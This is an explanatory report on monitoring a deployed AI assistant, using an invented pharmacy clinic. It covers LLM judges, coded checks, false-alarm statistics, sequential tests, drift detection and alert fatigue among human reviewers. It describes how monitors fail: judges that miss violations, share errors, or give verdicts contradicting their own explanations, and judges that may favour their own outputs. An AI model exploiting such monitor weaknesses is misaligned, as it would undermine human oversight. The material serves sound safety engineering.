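The judge with the highest overall agreement missed more than half of the violations. The judge with the lowest agreement caught over 80% of them but flagged three in ten acceptable cases. A program that answered "met" every time would beat three of the five judges on overall agreement, although it would never raise an alert. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b, partly because the share of criteria it marked as met was closest to the physicians' share. That choice makes sense for scoring a model fairly, but a clinic might prefer a different balance between misses and false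 alarms. All five judges were released in 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested three newer judges, the fast, low-priced models GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 5,003 existing human verdicts from several domains. The table shows the range across the three models for seven of the nine datasets. Where several people had rated each text, the last column shows how often one rater matched the rounded average of the others.

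| What the judges assessed | Type of verdict | Judges' accuracy | Human raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry answers | Met or unmet | 76–79% | – |
| Chatbot replies about health | Met or unmet | 70–80% | – |
| Essays by language learners | Mostly levels on a scale | 14–30% | 51% |
| Single turns in a dialogue | Mostly levels on a scale | 58–61% | 64% |
| Whole dialogues | Mostly levels on a scale | 47–57% | 65% |
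| General assistant replies | Mostly levels on a scale | 39–55% | – |
| Answers to everyday questions | Mostly levels on a scale | 65–72% | 55% |

Even on yes-or-no criteria, the judges were wrong in at least a fifth of cases. Their ratings on scales look worse, partly because an exact match is harder with more levels. But for general assistant replies, a program that always gave the same rating would have been right 60% of the time, more often than any of the three judges.

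On the essays, human raters put about 36% of their ratings in the top two levels, while the LLM judges put less than 5% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, though they did not test this. The clinic's judge could be too strict for the same reason. If the pharmacists all accept "ask your pharmacist" as a referral but the rule doesn't say so, the judge may flag every answer with that phrase. Adding the unwritten convention to the rule may help more than changing the judge.

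Asking several judges to vote doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation. They took its 12 most confident errors from each of the seven datasets with rating scales. The LLM judges repeated 96% of those errors, but would have repeated only about 50% if the mistakes were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated nearly as many. Voting was never clearly more accurate than the best single judge. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a similar result from medicine, where combining judges only slightly improved their agreement with clinicians.

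A judge can also give different verdicts on the same item. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran Luna twice on 82 items, it gave the same verdict on 71. Consistency does not guarantee quality. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small judges whose verdicts were highly repeatable but only weakly related to those of human raters.

Judges may also favour text they wrote themselves, so the clinic should use different models as assistant and judge. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) notes that medical LLMs often fail to withhold an answer when the evidence is uncertain, and that judges may have the same weakness. If a patient mentions only "my heart pills", the judge should answer "cannot assess", but it may guess that the pills include a blood thinner.

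### A correct description with the wrong verdict

A judge's explanation can be accurate even when its verdict is wrong, and an experiment from August 2026 suggests how this might happen. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) had three small models call a software tool repeatedly. In each test run, one call returned an invalid result, such as one with a wrong checksum (a number used to detect corrupted data). Mao then read the explanations from 72 test runs to see whether the models called the result unusual.

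In the most informative comparison, Mao had the models explain each failure immediately but did not tell them that the call had failed. Qwen3 8B described the wrong checksum in all three runs, but twice concluded that nothing unusual had happened and once hedged. Llama 3.1 8B called the failure anomalous twice and hedged once, and Mistral 7B hedged all three times. When Mao told them that the call had failed, all three models called it anomalous every time.

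This result gives the clinic a reason to compare the judge's verdict with its explanation. A judge might write that the assistant recommended 6 grams of paracetamol and still return "met". A simple program could look for such contradictions, at least for rules with numbers in them. The result also suggests asking the judge a specific question, such as whether the dose exceeds 4 grams, rather than whether anything looks wrong.

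But the experiment does not show how often LLM judges make this mistake. The models were explaining results from a tool they were using and had no written rule to apply. A rule stating that every wrong checksum is a violation would have spared them from deciding what counts as unusual. Their instructions also forbade them to recompute the checksum. The main comparison had only three runs per model, so the exact numbers are not very informative, and all three models are much smaller than those a clinic would probably use.

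### How the families compare

No study here tested all three families on the same task, so the table below is a rough guide.

| | Coded checks | Probabilistic norms | LLM judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Cost** | An engineer's time to write each rule, then very little per check | Many hours of experts' time, then little per check | Little time to set up, but a charge for every verdict |
| **Speed** | Usually fast enough to check an answer before the patient sees it | Similar for a small network | Often several seconds per verdict |
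| **Coverage** | Only what somebody has written code for | A fixed set of outputs, inputs and contexts | Any rule in ordinary language |
| **Explainability** | Shows the exact condition that failed | Shows the probabilities behind the alert | Gives a written reason, which may not match the verdict |
| **Typical errors** | Misreads free text and misses unexpected wordings | Relies on poor or outdated probabilities | Differs from experts in strictness, contradicts itself and shares other judges' errors |

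Jev judged all of Rao and Callison-Burch's test items in 29 seconds for about six cents. Of the LLM judges, Luna cost 29 times as much and took about 14 minutes, and Gemini cost 325 times as much. If the clinic checked 40 rules on 10,000 conversations a day, and each verdict cost the same as in the test, it would pay roughly $5 a day for Jev, $150 for Luna and $1,600 for Gemini. Jev was significantly less accurate than the LLM judges in only four of 27 comparisons. But it would give the duty pharmacist a probability with no explanation, so she would have to find the problem in the conversation herself.

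Rao and Callison-Burch also tried a cascade, in which Jev gives the verdict when it is confident and passes uncertain cases to an LLM judge. On most datasets, this matched the best LLM judge for less than half the cost. But it barely improved accuracy. With low-priced LLM judges, the gain over the best single judge was at most 2.7 percentage points. The gain was small because Jev's confident mistakes never reach the LLM judge, which would usually repeat them anyway.

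A second detector therefore helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. At the clinic, an LLM judge might recognise that "the rat poison my heart doctor gave me" means warfarin but fail to notice that two tablets every four hours adds up to 6 grams a day, while a coded check would calculate the dose correctly but miss the warfarin. Extra detectors also use computing time, so Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues advise engineers to identify which parts of a system face a real risk and monitor only those.

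They also recommend testing the monitors, which is easier than testing the model because a monitor usually returns a yes or no. An engineer at the clinic could take 50 acceptable answers about paracetamol, change the dose in each to an overdose, and count how many of the changed answers raise an alert. Running the same rule on the 50 originals would show how often it raises a false alarm.

LLM judges need this kind of test for every rule. *AI Consilium* cites a comparison of five judges with clinicians, in which the best judge matched the clinicians' ratings on only some of the eleven criteria. It recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, because a judge that is good at spotting missing facts may be bad at recognising unsafe treatment. The clinic's pharmacists would have to label acceptable and unacceptable answers for each rule, and repeat the test whenever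 the supplier updates the judge.

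## Why rare failures produce mostly false alarms

Suppose an engineer at the clinic tests a detector on 500 unacceptable answers and 500 acceptable ones. The detector raises an alert on 450 of the unacceptable answers and five of the acceptable ones, so 99% of its alerts are correct. In real use, the assistant may break a critical expectation in only one conversation in a thousand. At that rate, the detector would send the duty pharmacist about 11 false alarms for every correct alert, even if it worked as well as in the test.

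### Working out the share of correct alerts

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how the share of correct alerts depends on the base rate. Let b be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. Violations that raise an alert make up b × s of all conversations, and acceptable conversations that raise one make up (1 − b) × f. The positive predictive value is therefore

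PPV = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f).

Say the clinic's assistant breaks a critical expectation in 10 of its 10,000 daily conversations, so b is 0.001. The table compares two invented settings of the detector.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Correct alerts per day | 9 | 7 |
| False alarms per day | 100 | 10 |
| All alerts per day | 109 | 17 |
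| Share of alerts that are correct | 8% | 41% |
| Violations without an alert | 1 | 3 |

Which setting is better depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. But in both settings, most alerts are false because there are 9,990 acceptable conversations that the detector could wrongly flag.

Higher sensitivity would hardly help. If setting A caught all ten violations, the share of correct alerts would rise only from 8% to 9%. For half of the alerts to be correct at 90% sensitivity, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or one false alarm per 1,100 acceptable conversations.

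If engineers improved the assistant until there was only one violation a day, setting A would still produce about 100 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct. On a day with 100 violations, nearly half of its alerts would be correct. So if a pharmacist notices that a larger share of the alerts are false, the detector may be working as well as before and the assistant may have improved.

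Because failures are rare, the absence of an alert also looks more informative than it is. In setting A, 99.99% of the conversations without an alert are acceptable, compared with 99.9% of all conversations.

LLM judges can have much higher false-positive rates than either setting. The judge that Ren chose for the midwives' assistant had a sensitivity of 68% and a false-positive rate of 16%. About 15% of the criteria in that test were unmet, so roughly 42% of its "unmet" verdicts were correct. At the same rates, the clinic would get about seven correct alerts and 1,600 false alarms a day, so 0.4% of alerts would be correct. The judge might do better on routine conversations than on test questions, but it would need a far lower false-positive rate for most of its alerts to be correct.

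### Axelsson's argument about intruders

Stefan Axelsson applies this reasoning to software that detects attackers in a computer network in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring how rare something is. He illustrates it with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

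Axelsson then imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, which together produce a million log entries a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten entries, so two in every 100,000 entries belonged to an intrusion. The table shows what share of alerts would be correct.

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Share of alerts that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
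| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

He concluded that the false-positive rate limits such a detector's usefulness more than its sensitivity does. He also expected this problem to worsen, because faster computers would write more log entries without a matching increase in attacks.

Axelsson assumed these figures rather than measuring them, but the argument holds whenever the base rate is very low. The clinic's base rate is 50 times higher than his, so its detector doesn't have to be as accurate. Still, with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, only 41% of the clinic's alerts would be correct, compared with 2% in Axelsson's example.

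### Many checks, every day

The clinic also watches totals, such as the share of patients referred to hospital or the number of questions about each drug. Suppose it runs 20 of these checks, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on an ordinary day. If the checks are independent, the chance of no false alarms that day is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. The clinic would get at least one false alarm on about 18% of days, and in about three weeks out of four.

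Real checks are often related. A busy Monday might push up several totals at once, so false alarms would come in groups on fewer days. The average would still be one false alarm every five days.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of checks. To keep the overall chance at 1% a day, the clinic would allow each check only 0.05%. This works whether or not the checks are related, although it is stricter than necessary if they are. Each check also needs stronger evidence, so it will miss more small but real changes.

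The average time between false alarms is often easier to plan with than a daily percentage. An 18% chance of a false alarm each day means a day with a false alarm every five or six days on average, and a 1% chance means one every 100 days. Because these are averages, a false alarm can come much sooner. At 1% a day, there is a 26% chance of at least one in the first 30 days.

### A simulated month without drift

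Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted the false alarms from five drift detectors over 30 simulated days. The test used Adult Income, a standard dataset of personal details with 14 features, such as age. Each day's batch came from the same data as the reference, so there was no drift and every alert was false.

The population stability index (PSI) sorts the values of a feature into ten bins and measures how much the share in each bin has changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the whole distribution of a feature. LSDD and MMD compare all the features together, and adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell new records from old ones. In a separate experiment, Singh gradually raised people's ages by up to 20 years to test whether the detectors detected the change. The table shows averages over five repetitions, and the last column uses batches of 200.

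| Detector | False-alarm days, batch of 50 | Batch of 100 | Batch of 150 | Batch of 200 | Share of drift days detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 84% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 46% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0% |

PSI raised an alert almost every day with batches of 50 or 100. Fifty records spread over ten bins leave about five in each, and chance alone can easily turn five into two or nine. Singh used the usual PSI threshold of 0.2 for every batch size, without adjusting for the greater random variation in small batches. A clinic that ran PSI separately on each rarely prescribed drug could have the same problem, even with 10,000 conversations a day. MMD raised almost no alerts, but it also missed every drift that Singh introduced.

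The results on the Bonferroni correction are unreliable. Singh writes that it greatly reduced false alarms for KS, MMD and LSDD, and a chart appears to show this. But the tables in the appendix give the same counts with and without the correction at every batch size. They also contain no detection rates for the corrected tests, so they don't support the claim that the correction made the tests less sensitive. The paper also gives the corrected significance level as 0.007, but 0.05 divided by 14 is about 0.0036.

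Even the uncorrected counts look low. A single test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm on about 1.5 days in 30, but the KS test averaged 0.4 or fewer, so the thresholds may not have worked as described. The finding about PSI and small batches doesn't depend on the correction, but it comes from one dataset of ordinary records and may not apply to a chatbot's conversations.

### Tests that allow constant checking

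An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the data are tested once, at a time chosen in advance. Monitoring software may test the data again after every new case and raise an alert the first time the result seems significant, which raises the overall chance of a false alarm well above 5% as cases accumulate.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms on scores from an LLM judge. Each time a new score arrived, a program ran a significance test at the 5% level on the most recent scores. In simulations where nothing changed, it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs with one dataset and 67% with another.

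A Bonferroni correction is awkward here because nobody knows how many checks there will be. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) considers dividing a fixed false-alarm probability over an endless series of checks, with half for the first, a quarter for the second and so on. The hundredth check would then need an impossible amount of evidence. A schedule that shrinks more slowly gives the hundredth check about 0.0003% when the total is 5%. Both schedules waste evidence because they ignore how much each check has in common with the last.

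A sequential test is designed for constant checking. One way to build it is with imaginary bets. Suppose a pharmacist reads randomly chosen conversations, and the clinic wants an alert if more than 1% are violations. The test starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 10.9 for every violation, and multiplies it by 0.9 for every acceptable conversation. If exactly 1% are violations, the average multiplier is

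0.01 × 10.9 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 1,

so the stake doesn't grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of the stake *ever* reaching 20 is at most one in 20. If the clinic raises an alert at 20, it has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often it looks. Two violations among the first 18 conversations would be enough for an alert.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use related mathematics to monitor a model's error rate. Their method calculates a cautiously high estimate of the normal error rate from labelled cases collected before release. After release, it updates a cautiously low estimate of the current error rate as the true labels arrive. It raises an alert only when the low estimate exceeds the high one by more than an agreed tolerance, such as five percentage points. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, δ.

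The clinic could also start a new test every day and raise an alert when any test does. It can then react faster to a late change, because the newest tests don't include months of earlier good results. But this no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Instead, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ days, which is 100 days when δ is 1%.

In Li's experiment, a sequential test raised false alarms in about 3% of the runs without a change, within its limit of 10%. An older method called Page–Hinkley also kept false alarms low, at 8% and 3% on the two datasets. But when Li switched the judge to a slightly more lenient model, Page–Hinkley detected the change in only 8% and 40% of runs, compared with 97% and 83% for the sequential test.

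### The price in slower detection

A test that rarely raises false alarms has to wait for more evidence. In the betting example, if violations rose from 1% to 10%, the stake would reach 20 after 20 to 40 conversations on average. If they rose only to 3%, the test would need smaller bets and about 230 to 310 conversations. Both estimates assume the problem was there from the start. If 100 acceptable conversations came first, the stake in the first test would shrink to about 0.00003 and take much longer to reach 20.

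*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) derives a general version of this. The worst-case detection delay grows with log(1/δ), where δ is the limit on false alarms, and with the time before the change. It shrinks as the violation becomes more severe. Because the dependence on δ is logarithmic, tightening the limit from 5% to 1% requires only about half as much evidence again. A small change in the error rate is a greater obstacle to fast detection than a stricter limit.

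A rise in rare failures can take months to detect. Suppose violations at the clinic doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% of conversations. Even with the best possible bets, a pharmacist would have to review at least 7,700 random conversations on average before a sequential test with a 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm detected the change. At 50 a day, that would take five months.

An AI could provide more labels, but it makes mistakes. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine many AI-generated labels with a few true ones, which they use to correct the AI's bias. They tested this on a small language model that answered questions, with one true label and 15 AI-generated ones at each step. The questions became harder from step 200. The average error since the start passed the limit at step 280, and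 the monitor raised an alert around step 500. A monitor that used only the true labels raised one at about step 530.

With GPT-4.1, a better AI labeller, the alert came earlier, at about step 450. The method kept false alarms below the set limit in tests, but the default limit was a 25% chance of ever raising one. A clinic that wanted a stricter limit would have to wait longer for an alert.

A simpler method can be faster when the clinic wants to stop a bad answer while the assistant is still writing it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared a single threshold, set using labelled examples, with sequential tests. For wrong solutions to maths problems, the threshold raised an alert about halfway through. The sequential tests caught more wrong solutions, but much later.

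A guarantee about false alarms is useful only if its limit is low enough. The lowest limit that Schirmer and colleagues tested allows false alarms on 5% of acceptable outputs, which would still be far too many for the clinic. For a limit of 0.1%, their simpler calibration formula would require at least 999 labelled acceptable conversations, and the detector would have to flag none of them. The study also found that results depended heavily on which score the threshold was applied to. With the false-alarm rate near 30%, a threshold on scores from a separate model that checked each step caught over 90% of a weak model's wrong solutions, while a threshold on the weak model's own confidence caught about half.

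### Guarantees that depend on assumptions

These guarantees hold only if the data meet their mathematical assumptions. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a sequential monitor on AI models that forecast quantities such as electricity use and traffic. The method assumes that the scores it monitors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. On artificial scores that met this condition, the monitor raised an alert in at most one of 60 runs. On real data, with the false-alarm limit set at 5%, it raised an alert in all 135 runs, when about seven would have been expected had the guarantee held.

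The real data may have contained genuine changes, but Han and Qu also ran the whole system on artificial data without drift, and it raised alerts in all 60 runs. The system's scores therefore violated the assumption even without drift, although the test did not show which part of the system was responsible. On one of the real datasets, responding automatically to the alerts also made the forecasts much worse.

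Podkopaev and Ramdas's method lets the data change over time but assumes that cases are independent. The clinic's conversations often aren't independent, because one drug shortage can bring hundreds of similar questions in a week. Han and Qu recommend publishing the number of alerts on clean data alongside any guarantee. The clinic could count the alerts from running its monitor on a past month that the pharmacists had already checked.

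### False alarms about drift and about rules

An alert about a broken rule usually points to a conversation. The duty pharmacist can read it, compare it with the rule and decide within minutes whether the alert is false. An alert about drift points to a day or a month of data, and there may be no single conversation that shows whether the alert is false.

A drift alert can also be a false alarm when the detector has correctly found a change. If patients ask more questions about cough syrup and the assistant answers them all correctly, the inputs have changed but there is no violation. Bonferroni corrections and sequential tests reduce alerts caused by chance, but they don't prevent alerts about real but harmless changes. More data can make these alerts more common. With 10,000 conversations a day, a statistical test could detect that the patients' average age has shifted by about half a year,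 which probably makes no difference to the quality of the answers.

This is why Podkopaev and Ramdas test for a rise in errors instead of for any change. In one experiment, they gave distorted images of handwritten digits to a model trained on clean ones. Moving the digits looked to a person like the least serious distortion, but it was the only one that consistently caused a harmful loss of accuracy. They also showed that a common kind of drift test reacted to slow drift in much the same way whether or not the drift was harmful. *WATCH* (2025) offers a compromise, a monitor that adapts to mild changes and raises alerts about severe ones. But measuring harm directly requires knowing the correct answers, which the clinic often lacks.

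A score can also fall because the LLM judge has changed. If the supplier updates the judge, the assistant may seem to get worse even though its answers are the same as before. To detect this, Li has the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-rated answers. These answers don't change, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. With 200 fixed answers and frequent rescoring, this method detected a real change of judge in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 answers and less frequent rescoring, it detected the change in only 7% of runs.

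The clinic can avoid some alerts about harmless change by stating in advance which changes are acceptable. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) describes sequential monitors that compare observations with a model of permitted behaviour. The model can allow a range of probabilities. The chance of ever raising a false alarm against it stays below a chosen limit, and an event that the model rules out triggers an alert at once. The clinic's rule that between 2% and 4% of patients should be referred to hospital could serve as such a model. A drift detector might report a rise from 2.5% to 3.5% because it is a real change, but this monitor would be unlikely to raise an alert because both rates are within the permitted range.

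## How people respond to frequent false alarms

With the detector at setting A, the duty pharmacist at the invented clinic gets 109 alerts a day, of which nine are correct. If each alert takes three minutes to check, she spends almost five and a half hours a day on them, including five hours on conversations with nothing wrong. She may well start to skim the alerts or close some unread.

### What counts as alert fatigue

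Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to alerts, so a low response rate alone doesn't show it. If the pharmacist checks all 109 alerts and dismisses the 100 false ones, she has dismissed 92% of them without making a mistake. To show fatigue, the clinic would have to find that she now misses correct alerts she would have acted on if there had been fewer alerts or more of them had been correct.

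Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, give a more formal definition. They surveyed research on the centres where analysts watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks. Their definition uses three quantities:

- the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision
- the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly call malicious
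- the fall in an analyst's accuracy during a shift, ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t), where Q(t) is the accuracy after time t

Alert fatigue occurs when at least one of these measures exceeds a limit that suits the organisation. Only the fall in accuracy measures a decline directly, but overall accuracy can be misleading when most alerts are false. A pharmacist who dismissed all 109 alerts unread would be right in 92% of cases. The clinic should therefore measure what share of the correct alerts she acts on.

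People can also avoid fatigue by never using the alerts. One participant in the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that the staff had no fatigue because the alerts were ineffective and nobody relied on them.

### Three explanations

The pharmacist may have too little time to check every alert properly. She may have become habituated, meaning that she responds less to alerts because she has seen so many, as people who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains. Or she may have reasonably judged that most alerts are wrong and deserve little attention. The table shows what would distinguish these explanations.

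| Explanation | She responds less to correct alerts when | She responds more again when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too little time | More alerts arrive per hour, or each takes longer to check | A colleague shares the queue |
| Habituation | The same kind of alert keeps appearing, even if it is usually correct | The alert looks different, or she has had a break from it |
| Reasonable judgement | A smaller share of alerts is correct | A larger share is correct |

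It is hard to tell from ordinary records why people respond to false alarms as they do, because the possible causes usually change together. If an engineer lowers the detector's threshold, the pharmacist reviewing its alerts gets more of them, sees the same kinds more often, and finds that a smaller share are correct. A good experiment would change one cause at a time, for example by halving the number of alerts while keeping the same share correct.

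People who correctly judge that most alerts are wrong can still make bad decisions. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) mention probability matching, in which people act on a signal about as often as acting pays off. If the pharmacist opened 8% of her alerts at random, she would read about nine a day and find, on average, fewer than one of the day's nine correct alerts. That might be acceptable for alerts about long-winded answers, but not for alerts about overdoses.

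### Alerts in medicine

Clinicians override (dismiss without following) 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, according to a 2006 review that Ancker and colleagues cite. Many overrides are justified because the clinician has information about the patient that the software lacks, so these percentages don't measure alert fatigue.

Ancker and colleagues tried to separate overload from habituation. They analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders. The clearest results concern the reminders, because clinicians accepted less than 1% of the drug alerts and that rate could hardly fall further.

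Clinicians who saw more patients or had more appointments in a year were no less likely to accept reminders. But acceptance fell by 30% with each additional reminder per appointment, and by 10% with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already received them for the same patient that year.

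To test for habituation, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders over time. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one of them, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65. The drop probably happened because many patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. The researchers concluded that uninformative alerts and complex work contribute to fatigue, and that they had no evidence of habituation.

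This conclusion is plausible, but the data do not clearly separate the explanations. A reminder that a clinician rejected last month probably contains nothing new, so ignoring it may be reasonable. But seeing it again is also another exposure to the same signal, so habituation could explain the result too. The number of appointments in a year is a poor measure of time pressure, since a part-time clinician can have few appointments and still be rushed in every one. The test of new reminders is more direct, but it covered only six reminders, and the clinicians were already getting thousands of others a year.

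Clinicians rejected 88% of a reminder's repeats when they had rejected it the first time, and 52% when they had accepted it. They may have made a decision about the patient and kept to it. But the same gap would appear if some clinicians rejected nearly everything and others read each reminder carefully.

Other studies cited by Ancker and colleagues had mixed results. In one, doctors received alerts about patients who might join a clinical trial, and their response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. That fits habituation, though the doctors may also have learned that few of the alerts were useful. In another, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after their hospital removed irrelevant alerts. Less fatigue could explain this, but the rate could also have fallen without any change in the pharmacists' behaviour. For example, if they override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital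 removes 50 that they always override, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%.

Newer reviews confirm that alerts are a burden but add little about the cause. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts from devices worn by patients. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Some nurses ignored alarms, and some staff switched them off. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift rated themselves less vigilant and overrode more alerts than those who got fewer than 10, though the nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients.

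### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Joachim Meyer, a human factors researcher, distinguished two ways people can trust an alarm. Compliance is the tendency to act when the alarm sounds, and reliance is the tendency to take no precautions while it is silent. At the clinic, a pharmacist complies when she opens an alert and phones the patient. She relies on the detector when she skips conversations it hasn't flagged.

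In Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend only on how often alarms are correct, and reliance only on how often silence is correct. False alarms should therefore make people slower to act on an alarm without making them worry more when it is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this experimentally in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; published as a journal article in 2007).

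Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge. They had to press a key if the gauge left its safe range, which took some mental arithmetic to work out. After practice, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left the safe range in 40 of them. One group had no help. The other three groups each had a voice alarm. One group's alarm was perfect, another's gave 32 false alarms, and the third's missed 32 of the 40 times the gauge left the safe range. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

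The table shows how often the alarm was correct for each group and how the students did on the gauge task. The detection score (d′) measures how well the students distinguished failures from normal readings, and higher is better. Response times are for failures on which the alarm sounded, or for the corresponding trials in the group without an alarm.

| Group | Alarms that were correct | Silences that were correct | Detection score | Response time |
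| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No alarm | – | – | 3.03 | 0.91 s |
| Perfect alarm | 100% | 100% | 3.20 | 0.41 s |
| False alarms | 56% | 100% | 2.04 | 1.69 s |
| Misses | 100% | 56% | 2.61 | 0.37 s |

Misses didn't reduce compliance. Students whose alarm sometimes missed problems reacted to an alarm as fast as those with a perfect one. False alarms reduced compliance so much that students who got them did worse than those with no alarm at all. These students didn't ignore the alarm, though. They agreed with 93% of the correct alarms and 35% of the false ones, so they were probably checking the gauge before they responded.

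The false alarms also reduced reliance, contrary to Meyer's analysis. Even before any alarm had sounded, students in the false-alarm group were worse at keeping the joystick target in place than students with a perfect alarm. They seem to have kept glancing at the gauge, although it was always fine when the alarm was silent.

Dixon and colleagues' conclusion that false alarms do more damage than misses may not hold at the clinic. The students could see the gauge and caught 95% of the failures that the alarm missed, whereas nobody at the clinic routinely reads the conversations without alerts. More than half of the alarms in the false-alarm group were correct, compared with 8% of alerts at setting A. The students could also check an alarm in a second or two, while a pharmacist who needs three minutes might skip the check. The study was small, with only about eight students per group.

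People may notice false alarms more than misses, which could explain the effect on reliance. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, made both errors equally visible. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before most images, they saw a red cue signalling a 3 or a green cue signalling none. After every image, they learned the right answer.

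The researchers compared how readily students reported a 3 with and without the cues. Students followed red cues just as much when the green cues were less accurate. But when only 75% of red cues were correct, students ignored the green cues, even though 90% of those were correct. When 95% of red cues were correct, students did rely on the green ones. The asymmetry therefore remained even though students could see both kinds of error, perhaps because people fear missing something more than raising a false alarm.

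Ignoring the green cues was a mistake, because students in all four groups would have done better by following the cues. The students let errors in one kind of cue reduce their trust in another, which is evidence against the idea that people's responses to unreliable alarms are purely a reasonable judgement. At the clinic, a pharmacist who is tired of false alarms might also start searching unflagged conversations herself. She could find violations that the detector missed, but she would have less time for the alerts.

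### Reviewers who stop using the alerts

Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, monitors public health data such as hospital admissions. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group first tried using statistical alerts to flag unusual values, but received tens of thousands of alerts a day. The reviewers gave up on the alerts and inspected the data by hand, choosing where to look by intuition, for instance from what they had heard on the news.

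The reviewers then missed important events, especially in smaller regions and in the kinds of data that the screen did not show first. Searching by hand also tired them. Joshi and colleagues later replaced the alerts with a ranked list. Their account covers only three reviewers and comes from the team that built the replacement, but it shows that people can lose trust in both the alerts and the absence of alerts.

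When the alerts they read were uninteresting, the reviewers also could not tell whether the day was calm or the thresholds were badly set, and better concentration would not have helped. The same could happen at the clinic. If the pharmacist opens ten of the day's 109 alerts at random, there is about a 40% chance that all ten are false, even though nine of the 109 are correct. She might wrongly conclude that nothing serious happened that day or that the detector is useless.

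Security analysts can have even less reason to expect an alert to be correct. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one security operations centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. An analyst there who checked one random alert a minute for eight hours a day would find one linked to a real attack about once every 21 working days.

According to the survey, analysts cope by writing rules that suppress whole groups of alerts, by skimming for high-severity alerts, or by trusting the software's severity scores too much. These habits save time, but analysts can miss an attack that triggers only alerts they suppress or skip. It is less certain that analysts' decisions get worse as false alarms accumulate, because the main evidence cited is analysts' own impressions from interviews, and few of the survey's 87 core studies tested anything in a working centre.

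### People who review AI behaviour

People who review an AI may respond differently from nurses and security analysts. A drug alert interrupts a doctor while prescribing and is about the doctor's own decision. The clinic's duty pharmacist has set aside time for alerts, and they are about the assistant's answers rather than her own, so she may be more patient with them. But each check may take more effort, because a fluent answer with a wrong dose looks much like a correct one.

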